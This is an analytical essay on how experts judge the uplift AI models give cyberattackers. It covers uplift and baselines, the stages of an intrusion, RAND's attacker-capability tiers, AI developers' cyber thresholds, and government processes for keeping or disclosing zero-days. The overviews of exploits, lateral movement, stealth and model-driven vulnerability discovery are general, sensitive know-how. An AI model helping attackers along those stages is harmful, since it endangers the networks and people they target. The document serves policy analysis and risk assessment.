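# Secret and open expertise in judging how much AI helps hackers

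## What has to be known to judge whether AI helps hackers

AI models can now do a good part of a hacker's work. They find flaws in software, write programs that exploit them, and carry out parts of a break-in with little human help. The AI company Anthropic announced one such model, Claude Mythos, in April 2026. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Mythos had independently found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

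Governments have to decide what to do about such models. The United States has given part of that decision to the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that breaks codes, intercepts foreign communications and hacks foreign networks. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Under the voluntary scheme, developers can let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

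Criminals and spies were breaking into networks long before language models existed, so knowing that a model can hack isn't enough to judge how much more dangerous it makes anyone. That also requires knowing what attackers could already do. Intelligence agencies keep some of this knowledge secret. The rest is public, in hacking contests, published research, reports on real attacks and the records of AI companies. People who have to judge AI models disagree about how much the secret knowledge adds.

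### Uplift and baseline

*Uplift* is the usual word for how much more an attacker achieves with an AI model than without it. The *baseline* is what the attacker can do without that model. If the attacker succeeds with probability p₀ at baseline and p₁ with the model, the uplift in success is p₁ − p₀. Uplift can also be measured in time or money, usually as a ratio, so cutting a job from ten days to two is a fivefold speed-up.

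These measures can diverge. The Google DeepMind study *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes capability uplift, where more people become able to launch sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, where attacks get faster and more numerous. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) adds target uplift, where an attacker can go after larger and better-defended victims than before.

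The right baseline depends on the question being asked. Murray and colleagues use a world in which attackers make negligible use of AI, which is sensible for estimating what AI as a whole does to cybercrime. It is the wrong baseline for deciding whether to release one more model, because attackers already have the older models and only the difference the new one makes is relevant.

Uplift depends on what an attacker already has and can do, so a model's test score doesn't measure it, although people often treat it as if it did. CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* reports that Anthropic set two of its models to attack flaws in the Firefox browser. Mythos Preview produced a working attack 181 times in several hundred attempts, and the older Claude Opus 4.6 did so twice. That is an enormous difference between the models, but the scores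 are the same whoever the attacker is. An attacker who already has a working Firefox attack gains little from the newer model's improvement. Another might gain a great deal, or might get into the browser and then not know what to do next.

Measuring uplift requires comparing people who have the model with people who don't. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial, run at the research organisation RAND between September 2025 and January 2026. The researchers asked 157 participants to complete three simulated attacks and gave AI tools to a randomly chosen half of the participants. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technically trained participants. Almost nobody completed the two harder attacks, with or without AI, and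 most of the differences were too small to rule out chance. The models also refused requests from half of the AI users, so the results reflect the models' safeguards as well as their abilities.

That result was soon out of date. In June 2026, a month after the trial appeared, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that they had given the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets a model act on a computer by itself. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, from prompts containing no real hacking knowledge. The better of the two models they used was Opus 4.6, which had managed two Firefox attacks. The second study had no control group, but the first roughly supplies one. If novices without AI almost never finish a challenge and a novice with Claude Code nearly always would, the uplift on that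 challenge is close to the largest possible. That uplift may not carry over to a real network, since nobody was defending these systems.

It is also not clear that beginners always gain most. SecurityBrief UK reported on a three-day contest run by the training company Hack The Box, in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Among elite teams, AI users completed up to 4.1 times as many tasks. Some weaker teams with AI were 12.5 per cent slower, according to Channel Insider's *Hack the Box*, because they got stuck in loops they couldn't recognise. The contest did not assign AI at random, so some of the gap may reflect which teams chose to use it. The slower results still support a complaint in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which avoids "uplift" as its main label because the word presupposes an improvement that the evidence doesn't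 always show.

### How an intrusion goes

Most public tests cover only one or two parts of a break-in. One of the better plain accounts of all the parts comes from Rob Joyce, who ran Tailored Access Operations, then the NSA's hacking unit. In January 2016 he gave a public talk, *Disrupting Nation State Hackers*, on how to defend against hackers like his own.

An attacker first chooses and studies a target. According to The Register's *NSA's top hacking boss explains how to protect your network* (2016), Joyce's teams worked out who the important people were, which email accounts mattered and how far the network extended, then watched until a way in appeared.

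A hacker can break in through a flaw in the target's software. Many flaws are publicly known and have a catalogue number and a repair (a *patch*), which the target may not have installed. A *zero-day* is a flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so no patch exists. Rodriguez and colleagues note that discovering one can take months of expert research.

To take advantage of a flaw, an attacker needs an *exploit*, which is code or a procedure that uses the flaw to make a system do what the attacker wants. Developing an exploit can be harder than finding the flaw. Many flaws only crash a program, and modern software has layers of protection, so attackers often need an *exploit chain*, a sequence of exploits used when no single one is enough.

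The next step is getting in, which an attacker can do without the previous two steps by sending an employee a malicious attachment, using a public flaw that nobody patched, or logging in with a stolen password. Joyce told his audience that people imagine states running their operations on zero-days, "but it's not that common". On big corporate networks, he said, persistence would do the job with less risk. He had some reason to play down his agency's stock of secret flaws, but the advice makes sense anyway, because an attacker who can log in with a password has no need to use up a zero-day.

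Joyce said that after breaking in, "rarely do you land where you need to be," a line quoted in Good Morning America. So the attacker has to learn how the network fits together, collect passwords, gain higher permissions and move from machine to machine (*lateral movement*). Joyce's teams often found administrators' passwords in scripts.

All this time the attacker has to stay hidden and keep a foothold that survives a restart or a changed password. MITRE, a non-profit whose ATT&CK catalogue of attackers' methods is a standard reference, lists these as two separate goals, stealth and persistence. In April 2026 it also separated stealth from breaking the defenders' security tools (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). Disabling those tools takes different skills from hiding among ordinary users.

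Last, the attacker does whatever the break-in was for: copying files out (*exfiltration*), encrypting them for ransom, or damaging equipment.

*Tradecraft* is the know-how of breaking into a network, staying hidden and reaching a goal inside it. Joyce described the core of it when he said his unit succeeded by knowing a network "better than the people who set it up" (quoted in Fortune, 2016).

### The same model in different hands

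Murray and colleagues treat an attack as a series of steps that must all succeed. The attack's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, given that the attacker has completed the earlier ones. This is a simplification, since real attackers retry and work around obstacles, but it explains why help with one step gives almost no uplift if the attacker already performs that step well or is almost certain to fail at another.

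In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, an intrusion has only two steps, getting a working exploit and then reaching the data before the defenders notice. A new model gives anyone at least an 80 per cent chance at the first step, adds one percentage point for a team that was already above that, and doesn't help with the second.

| Invented attacker | Working exploit, without and with the model | Reaching the data once in | Whole intrusion, without and with the model | Uplift |
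|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | 2%, 80% | 3% | 0.06%, 2.4% | 2.3 points |
| Criminal crew | 10%, 80% | 50% | 5%, 40% | 35 points |
| State hacking team | 95%, 96% | 90% | 85.5%, 86.4% | 0.9 points |

The crew gains a great deal because the model supplies the one thing it lacked. The state team gains almost nothing. The amateur's case is harder to judge, because the chance of success has gone up fortyfold but the amateur still fails more than 97 times in 100.

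These figures are not enough to estimate how much harm follows. Murray and colleagues estimate harm from four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that a try succeeds, and the damage when it does. A gain of 2.3 points matters a good deal if there are a hundred thousand amateurs. States could also benefit despite their high baseline, because the state team's tiny gain is per attempt. If the model also cut the work on each exploit from ten weeks to one, the team could take on many more targets with the same staff. Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that a shortage of experts has been the main limit on the strategic effect of cyber operations so far, and that AI will ease this shortage.

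### Four kinds of knowledge

An assessor may need four kinds of knowledge to fill in such a table with real numbers, and no one has all four.

- Particular unknown flaws: agencies, exploit sellers and independent researchers each know their own, and these are secret until someone discloses them (the US government decides about its own through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process).
- The skill of turning flaws into working exploits: agencies share this with private researchers and contest players, who publish much of it, though not always their best methods.
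- Operational tradecraft: state hackers and criminal crews have it at first hand and mostly keep it secret, while the firms that clean up after them see its traces and publish some.
- Knowledge of real attackers and targets: intelligence agencies, security firms, AI developers and the targets themselves each hold a piece, partly secret and partly public.

Someone strong in one of these four areas may be weak in another. A contest champion may write excellent exploits but never have had to stay unnoticed in a bank's network for six months. Assessors also need to know about AI, which none of the four covers. Even an expert hacker will underrate a model if he or she can't get it to perform at its best.

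### Who should be trusted to judge

The case for the agencies is that their people have carried out whole operations against defended networks and see what rival states do. An outsider who tests exploit-writing may be measuring the step that mattered least. Outsiders also can't fill in the bottom row of the table, because only a leading state and those who spy on it know its true baseline. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said "it would be insane not to do that" about giving the NSA access to the most capable hacking tools, though he also wanted the Commerce Department involved (Defense One, *'It would be insane' for spy agencies to lack early access*, 2026). In Ferren and Nguyen's *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Vinh Nguyen complains that AI companies see existential risk everywhere and lack the national-security experience to tell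 which risks are actionable. Even a critic, Hickok (2026), grants in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that secrecy has a purpose, because a published test could show adversaries which exploits the government can detect.

The case for the open community is that it knows a great deal and others can check its work. Joyce's remarks about zero-days are themselves public. Anyone can read how RAND ran its trial, and when newer tools made the result out of date, the same researchers said so in print within a month. An equally outdated classified assessment might keep guiding decisions, with no outsider able to object. In deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues' *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*, Steven Tiell points out that local governments and operators of critical infrastructure will have to act on assessments they cannot independently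 verify. Nguyen criticizes the agencies as well as the companies, writing that the national-security community lacks the technical depth to separate novel AI threats from familiar ones and has "no established tradecraft" for evaluating such systems. If he is right, long experience of hacking is a weaker qualification for judging AI's effect than it seems.

Chris Meserole, who heads an industry body of AI developers, told Congress in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) that uplift studies should use human operators suited to the threat being studied. RAND could recruit novices and technically trained volunteers, but it is hard to see how anyone would recruit a working Chinese or Russian intelligence unit. Public trials are therefore most informative about less capable attackers.

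Some people want the government to use both secret and open expertise. In June 2026, after reports that the government had told its civilian testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to stop publishing its findings, Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House. He called the NSA's expertise critical and asked that the civilian unit work alongside the agency and publish where possible (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* argues that some technical detail of the tests should stay classified, but that the government should state openly which capabilities make a model "covered", what standard of evidence applies, and how the NSA director reaches the decision.

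## Kinds of attacker, and who knows what each can already do

The amateur, the criminal crew and the state team in that table were invented. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report on protecting AI models from theft, has a scheme with figures that sorts attacks into five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions unchanged.

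| Level | People and time | Budget | What they start with | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyists; better hackers firing at random |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Their own hacking infrastructure | Lone professionals; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
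| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, one year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications | Many leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | Up to $1 billion | Access built up over decades | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

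The levels describe operations, so one group can appear at several of them. A leading state does most of its hacking at OC4 and saves OC5 for a handful of targets. RAND thinks the top countries can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. A skilled criminal gang is working at OC2 when it sends the same malicious email to everyone.

The OC4 budget of $10 million for 100 people over a year comes to $100,000 each, which hardly covers wages. The figure makes sense only because the attacker already has tools, servers and footholds. RAND warns that pricing an attack as if the attacker were starting from scratch overstates what it costs a state. For the same reason, a model that builds hacking tools cheaply saves a state less than it saves a beginner.

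The scheme can also measure uplift, because it rates attackers by human labour. If one person with $1,000 to spend on a model could do what ten professionals do in several months, the model would have raised that person from OC1 to OC3. But the measure is coarse. The budget rises a hundredfold between OC2 and OC3, and again between OC4 and OC5, so a model could make attackers many times more productive without moving them up a level.

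### What the developers' thresholds cover

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks, which state what a model would have to be able to do before the company adds safeguards or holds it back. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that Meserole heads, compared its members' cyber thresholds in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*. It found that they cluster around two abilities, helping people with little expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks and carrying out a whole attack with no human involved. Most of the frameworks don't discuss what highly skilled, well-funded groups would gain. According to the report, such groups may get less immediate value from the tools but could do great harm.

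OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. A model is "High" if it removes bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. At this level, OpenAI worries about more of the attacks that already happen. A model is "Critical" if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal. At this level, OpenAI worries about catastrophe from "unilateral actors", since one person or small group might be able to do what now takes a state.

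OpenAI's models reached both levels quickly. In late 2025 the company was planning as though each new model might be High (OpenAI, *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*). On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, would be Critical (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). Two days later it released the model broadly, with stronger protections (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). The scale has nothing above Critical, so a much stronger successor would get the same rating. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework.

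Anthropic has no cyber threshold. The Forum's comparison lists one, for models that could significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks, but Anthropic replaced its policy eleven days after the comparison came out. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by ai.rud.is on the company's latest risk report, more or less calls this odd, because hacking accounts for more of the changes in that report than anything else but has no chapter or rating.

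Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets a vague threshold. A model reaches it by giving enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale", but the company doesn't specify who would be getting the help.

The next table compares these thresholds with those of three other Forum members as of January 2026. The last column is an interpretation, because no company states its cyber threshold in RAND's terms.

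| Developer | What the model must do | Whose gain, in RAND's terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to attacking at scale | Mostly OC1 to OC3, attacking more often |
| OpenAI, Critical | Exploit zero-days in many hardened systems, or run novel attacks, unaided | Anyone, lifted towards OC4 or OC5 |
| Google DeepMind | Add expected harm at severe scale | Unspecified |
| Amazon | Help someone with undergraduate-level knowledge find and exploit valuable new flaws | OC1 to OC2 |
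| Microsoft, Critical | Help a low-skilled attacker exploit major flaws, or an expert team devise new attacks on hardened targets | OC1, or OC4 to OC5 |
| Meta | Break into a well-protected company network automatically, among other outcomes | Unspecified |

Microsoft is the exception to the Forum's finding, because the second half of its threshold is about strong attackers. The other companies consider states mainly as potential thieves of their models. Google DeepMind uses RAND's security levels to set how well developers should guard a model against theft, and notes that well-resourced states might want one that is good at hacking. Anthropic refers to the same levels only in its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Neither company has a cyber threshold for what a state could do with the model as an ordinary customer. Anthropic does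 distinguish between kinds of attacker for biological weapons, with one threshold for people with a basic technical background and another for a well-funded team.

The baselines are also old. OpenAI's is the tools available in about 2021, and Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI, so neither isolates what one more release adds. Google DeepMind addresses this later, when it considers what other public models can already do before deciding whether a release is acceptable.

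### Many weak attackers or a few strong ones

The Frontier Model Forum leaves open whether to worry more about many novices who together upset the balance between attack and defence, or about one strong attacker who can now carry out an enormous attack. The usual argument for worrying about novices is that there could be so many of them. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that better models could greatly expand the number of people able to attack. Novices also have fewer reasons to hold back. A state has to think about retaliation, and the Forum suggests that strong groups may pay more attention to international norms.

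The argument for focusing on strong attackers is that a model could help them do more damage, faster. They already know how to stay hidden and what to do once inside, so they can use every hour a model saves them for another operation.

The dispute depends on how much more damage a state's break-in does than an amateur's, as the invented figures from the earlier table can illustrate. If 100,000 amateurs each try once, a gain of 2.3 percentage points gives about 2,300 more successful break-ins. Suppose a state runs 100 operations a year and the model saves enough work for it to run 300. At the table's success rates, its successes rise by about 170, from about 86 to about 259. Those extra break-ins do more total harm than the amateurs' extra break-ins if each does over 13 times as much damage.

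That condition is easy to meet. NotPetya, malware that Russian military hackers released in 2017, did damage that the White House put at $10 billion, far more than a single amateur break-in at a small firm. But Russia carried out the NotPetya attack without a language model. A state also goes after its most valuable targets first, so the two hundred extra operations would probably matter less than the original hundred. And most state hacking is spying, whose harm is hard to measure in dollars.

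The amateurs' extra break-ins may be easier to prevent. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that even OC1 attackers could succeed with exposed passwords, badly configured systems and trickery, because these depend on the defender's mistakes. An organisation that fixes those mistakes shuts out many amateurs, whether or not they have AI, but not an attacker with a zero-day.

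Both camps tend to overlook the middle tier, OC3, and the developers' thresholds rarely single it out. In the invented table, the criminal crew had by far the largest gain per attempt, 35 points, because it had the tradecraft and lacked only the exploit. A thousand such crews trying once each would add 350 break-ins, and they would know what to steal and how to get paid for it. If real crews resemble the invented one, a model good at writing exploits does the most harm per user in this tier.

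### Cheap models, run many times

Which tier of attacker gains also depends on who can get and pay for a capable model. Anthropic and OpenAI can restrict access to their best models, and many attackers cannot afford to use them heavily. Cheaper models have fewer such limits, and some are *open-weight*, meaning that anyone can download them and run them without a company monitoring their use.

Mid-level models improved a great deal in 2026. Johnson (2026), in *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, reports on tests by XBOW, a company that builds AI systems for finding security flaws. By August, most of these models could do moderately complex tasks that required them to act on their own. Half a year earlier, they had struggled with such tasks and would get lost on long ones. XBOW's examples include the open-weight GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, xAI's Grok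 4.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, by then a little behind the frontier, missed 10 per cent of the flaws in XBOW's tests, where GPT-5 had missed 40 per cent. It also did better without seeing a program's source code than its predecessor did with it, which matters because an outside attacker usually can't see the code.

Albert Ziegler, XBOW's head of AI, argues that cheap models can now "come from behind and leapfrog the big frontier model", because users can afford to give them more time. If one run succeeds with probability p, and the runs are independent, at least one of n runs succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that succeeds one time in five therefore has an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs. If each run costs a tenth as much as a run of a frontier model that succeeds 60 per cent of the time, the ten runs cost the same as one frontier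 run and are more likely to produce a success.

Repeated runs of a model may not be independent. Anthropic researchers whom Johnson quotes found that AI agents often act alike where people would try different things, so a model that fails once may fail ten times in the same way. Repetition also carries more risk inside a target's network. An attacker can test an exploit a thousand times on their own copy of the software, but each clumsy attempt inside a bank's network gives the bank another chance to notice. Cheap models should therefore help more with writing exploits than with staying hidden, which again favours crews that already know how to stay hidden.

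Rich attackers can pay for repeated attempts too. In an Anthropic experiment on 15 open-source projects, agents working separately found 21 flaws with 6.5 million tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for models. Agents that shared information found 266 with 27 million, using about a third as many tokens per flaw. Johnson comments that few people or organisations could pay for research like this. An OC4 group could pay for it if it had access to the models.

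The tests use XBOW's own tasks, mostly against websites, and don't show how many criminals use such models. But they undermine any baseline that leaves out AI, because an attacker can already download a model that does well at many exploitation tasks.

### Who knows each tier's baseline

The best available evidence of what amateurs can already do comes from the control group in a published trial such as RAND's. Volunteers are imperfect stand-ins, since a real amateur may be more determined and can buy ready-made tools from other criminals.

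Police and incident responders, the firms that companies call in after a break-in, know the most about criminal groups. Police can seize a gang's servers and question its members, as an operation led by Britain's National Crime Agency did with the ransom gang LockBit in 2024. Some evidence also leaks. In 2022 someone published the internal chats of Conti, another ransom gang, which showed how it hired and paid people and divided up the work. Responders see how break-ins unfolded, and some publish summaries. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that AI developers use one of these, the *M-Trends* report from the security firm Mandiant, when they work out how attackers might use a model. But responders learn mostly about successful attacks on victims who noticed and could pay for help, so their data largely lacks the failed attempts needed to calculate a baseline success rate.

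Threat intelligence firms, which track hacking groups across many customers' networks, have the best open evidence on ordinary state groups. But RAND notes that most such groups stay in a network for years before anyone discovers them, so a report published today may describe what a group could do some time ago.

There is less public evidence about OC5 attackers than about those at lower levels. Many national-security experts told RAND's researchers that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The public information is mostly about the scale of state operations. RAND cites a Washington Post report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and a US defence budget of at least $3.7 billion for such operations in 2020. Outsiders can learn little from such figures about how long a top team needs for an exploit, or how often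 it fails. An agency knows this about its own teams, but it knows only as much about a rival's teams as it can learn by spying.

### Is secret knowledge needed only for the top tier?

RAND's research gives some support for letting outsiders judge OC1 to OC3 and leaving OC4 and OC5 to the agencies. Its researchers consulted experts on how feasible 38 methods of attack were at each level, on a scale from 1 to 5. The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5.

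The experts' opinions varied little on ordinary hacking, such as exploiting known flaws or stealing passwords. They differed more over physical break-ins, human spies and tampering with suppliers, where a language model probably helps less. But one hacking method, "direct access to zero-days at scale", was also among the most disputed. It means having a steady supply of unknown flaws instead of finding them one by one, and bug-finding models might give that to attackers who have never had it. To judge how far this would help a criminal gang, an assessor has to know what such a supply is worth in practice, and only strong states have much experience of that.

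Some knowledge about the lower tiers of attacker is also secret. Police withhold evidence for trials, and companies often hide how intruders got in. Someone assessing criminal groups may therefore need confidential files as much as someone assessing states does, but would get them from different people.

A more serious objection is that methods spread from the most capable attackers to less capable ones. In 2013 Der Spiegel published a catalogue of NSA spying devices in which USB plugs with hidden implants cost about $20,000 each. RAND mentions a USB cable, on open sale for $180, that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. Theft can make the spread much faster. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published tools stolen from the NSA, including EternalBlue, an exploit for Windows. Within three months EternalBlue had helped spread two worldwide outbreaks, NotPetya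 and WannaCry. The US government blamed NotPetya on Russia and WannaCry on North Korea, but criminals were also using EternalBlue to mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers.

Outsiders can add a method to the lower tiers' baseline once it spreads and becomes visible. That is enough for describing the present but not for forecasting, because someone who knows what top teams do now has an idea of what gangs may be doing in a few years. RAND collected many cases in which states developed a new kind of attack years or even decades before anyone else discovered it.

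AI could shorten that delay, since a model may discover what a state has kept secret, and cheap models then catch up. OpenAI seems to expect something similar. In October 2026, its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* described a limited "defender's window" before advanced offensive abilities become widely available. If a model under test comes up with a technique that only two or three agencies have used, an outside tester may log it as one more solved task. A tester from one of those agencies would recognise it and know that people far below OC5 were about to get it, but would also have a reason to keep quiet, because a public warning would reveal that the agency had the technique.

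## Secret stocks of software flaws and the official processes for keeping or disclosing them

Intelligence agencies have long had to choose between warning the public about a technique and keeping it for themselves. The technique is usually a zero-day in ordinary software. An agency that finds one can tell the software's maker, which can then patch it for everyone, or keep it secret and use it to spy. The flaws an agency keeps are part of its baseline, so an assessor estimating how much a bug-finding model would add to a leading state's abilities needs some idea of how many flaws the state already holds and how good they are.

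### Why agencies keep flaws

Deciding whether to keep or disclose a flaw used to be easier. Jason Healey (2016), a Columbia University researcher who led a six-month study of the American stock, points out that the Soviet Union used its own communications equipment, so breaking it put no American company at risk. Today governments, companies and criminals around the world use Windows and Cisco firewalls, so an agency that keeps a flaw secret to use against a rival also leaves networks in its own country vulnerable.

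Agencies keep some flaws anyway. Robert Hannigan, a former director of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, told The Cipher Brief that if an agency withholds nothing, "you have basically no tools to do the job". Rob Joyce, who had moved from the NSA to the White House by 2017, made a narrower case. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) reports his view that agencies need some flaws to catch highly skilled adversaries whom nobody would otherwise detect or stop. That argument fits his earlier remark that state hackers don't often need zero-days.

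To use a flaw, an agency also needs a reliable exploit, because a failed attempt may crash the machine and alert its owner. It has to know which targets run the vulnerable version and how to avoid setting off their security software. In 2017 the Washington Post reported that EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for Windows, could at first crash target computers, so staff nicknamed it EternalBlueScreen. The NSA went on using it for more than five years. A model that found the same flaw might also write the exploit, but it would lack information about which targets were vulnerable, which agencies get mostly from earlier spying.

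Stockpiled flaws can also lose their value quickly. *Auditing the Government's Vulnerability Stockpile* (Gaudion, 2024) borrows a comparison with raspberries from the China researchers Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso: "they go bad fast". Someone else may find the flaw, or the software company may remove it by accident in a new version. An agency therefore keeps needing new flaws, and a model that finds them could be useful even to an agency that has plenty today.

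### How the American process developed

Since 2010, the US government has had a written procedure for these decisions, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). An "equity" is an agency's stake in what happens to a flaw. At first, agencies mostly did not follow the procedure. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, says the NSA internally reviewed the flaws it held and other agencies were barely involved, according to *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, an article in the journalist Kim Zetter's newsletter, Zero Day.

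In January 2014, after Edward Snowden's leaks about NSA surveillance, Obama moved the final decision on whether to disclose a flaw from the NSA to the White House. That April, Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known for two years about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in encryption software that much of the web relied on. The government denied it and, to support the denial, told the public for the first time that it had a process for making these decisions and that the process favoured disclosure.

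Two years later the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools, and people in the technology industry demanded to know how the government decided whether to keep or disclose software flaws. According to Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017), the Trump administration responded in November 2017 by publishing a charter for these decisions.

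### From discovery to decision

Under the U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), a flaw goes through these steps:

1. An agency submits any flaw that is newly discovered and not publicly known. "Newly discovered" means found after 16 February 2010, so agencies did not have to submit older ones. The agency describes the flaw, lists the affected products and recommends disclosing it or keeping it. It must do this "as soon as practicable", with no fixed deadline.
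2. The NSA, which acts as the secretariat, notifies the other agencies within one business day.
3. An agency with a stake in the flaw has five business days to accept or dispute the recommendation. If it disagrees, specialists from the agencies involved get seven business days to reach a consensus.
4. If they fail, the Equities Review Board decides, by majority vote if necessary. An agency that loses can appeal to more senior officials.
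5. If the decision is to disclose, the submitting agency should tell the software company within seven business days where possible.
6. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board reconsiders it every year until someone discloses or fixes it. News that somebody else is exploiting the flaw triggers an earlier review.

The board has members from the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA, and the departments of State, Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce. A White House official chairs it, and it normally meets once a month. The board can choose options between secrecy and full disclosure, such as limiting how agencies use a flaw or telling only selected organisations how to protect themselves.

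The NSA is in an awkward position because it finds and uses flaws, has a say in decisions about them through the Defense Department, and also runs the secretariat. Healey backed a proposal from two former White House officials to move the secretariat to the Department of Homeland Security, which mainly does defensive work, but the 2017 charter left it at the NSA. He also wanted to ban agencies from using a flaw before the board had approved keeping it, because an agency could otherwise gain by delaying the process.

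The board has to weigh four groups of considerations. The defensive ones include how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely an attacker is to discover the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. The board weighs these against how useful the flaw is for spying, policing or military operations, and whether the agency could get the same result another way. The commercial and diplomatic considerations are how the government's relations with industry and with its allies would change if they learned that it had known about the flaw.

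Assessors of AI models have to answer similar questions. People who have sat on the board have had to predict, for each flaw, what a rival or a criminal could do with it and how soon they might find it. That experience is a good reason to involve the agencies. But no public record shows how often such predictions came true, and they are hard to make. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, told Zero Day that even Microsoft struggles to gauge the risk from many flaws, because it can't tell who has built the vulnerable code into medical devices or banking machines.

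### What never reaches the board

Paragraph 5.4 of the charter exempts flaws covered by agreements with partners, such as a foreign government or a private seller, and flaws tied to "sensitive operations". The details are in a classified annex. The agency concerned keeps its own list of these flaws and reports them to the board's chair, and the other members learn only how many there are.

A dispute in 2016 showed that a contract can keep a flaw out of review. The FBI paid an outside company for a tool that unlocked the iPhone of one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. According to Healey, the FBI bought the use of the tool but no rights to the flaw behind it, and a non-disclosure agreement stopped it from finding out more. Officials then concluded that they knew too little to make a review worthwhile. Zero Day adds that sellers want such agreements when they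 plan to sell the same flaw to other customers. If so, other hackers are especially likely to have some of the flaws that escape review.

The process also excludes misconfigured equipment and products designed without security features, although attackers constantly exploit both. Because the process is a policy, a president can change it without Congress, which has written only the reporting requirements into law.

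### Britain and China

Britain's process is similar but gives defenders a larger role. GCHQ and its defensive arm, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), described it in November 2018 in *GCHQ and the NCSC publish the UK Equities Process*. A panel of technical experts considers each flaw first, then an Equity Board does, and an oversight committee sits above both. The board's chair usually comes from the NCSC. ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community* quotes Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, as saying that disclosure is the default. The exceptions he gives are when there is an overriding intelligence case for secrecy or when disclosure could make the product's users less safe.

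Britain also lets the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who oversees the agencies' use of surveillance powers, observe the process. The Commissioner's staff sat in on a meeting of the board in 2019, according to the *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019*. The people who decide are still mostly intelligence officials. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a coalition of technology companies, criticises this in *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process* and asks for members from industry and non-governmental organisations.

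China's 2021 rule requires companies to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about them. It doesn't settle what Chinese agencies should do with flaws they find themselves. In their 2023 Atlantic Council report *Sleight of Hand*, Cary and Del Rosso traced a route by which the companies' reports can reach the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency. That ministry's hackers might then have a few days or weeks to use a flaw before the company releases a patch. Each flaw is useful only briefly, but companies keep reporting new ones. An assessor who assumed that Chinese state hackers had to discover every flaw themselves would overestimate how much a bug-finding model helps them.

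### How many flaws the United States keeps

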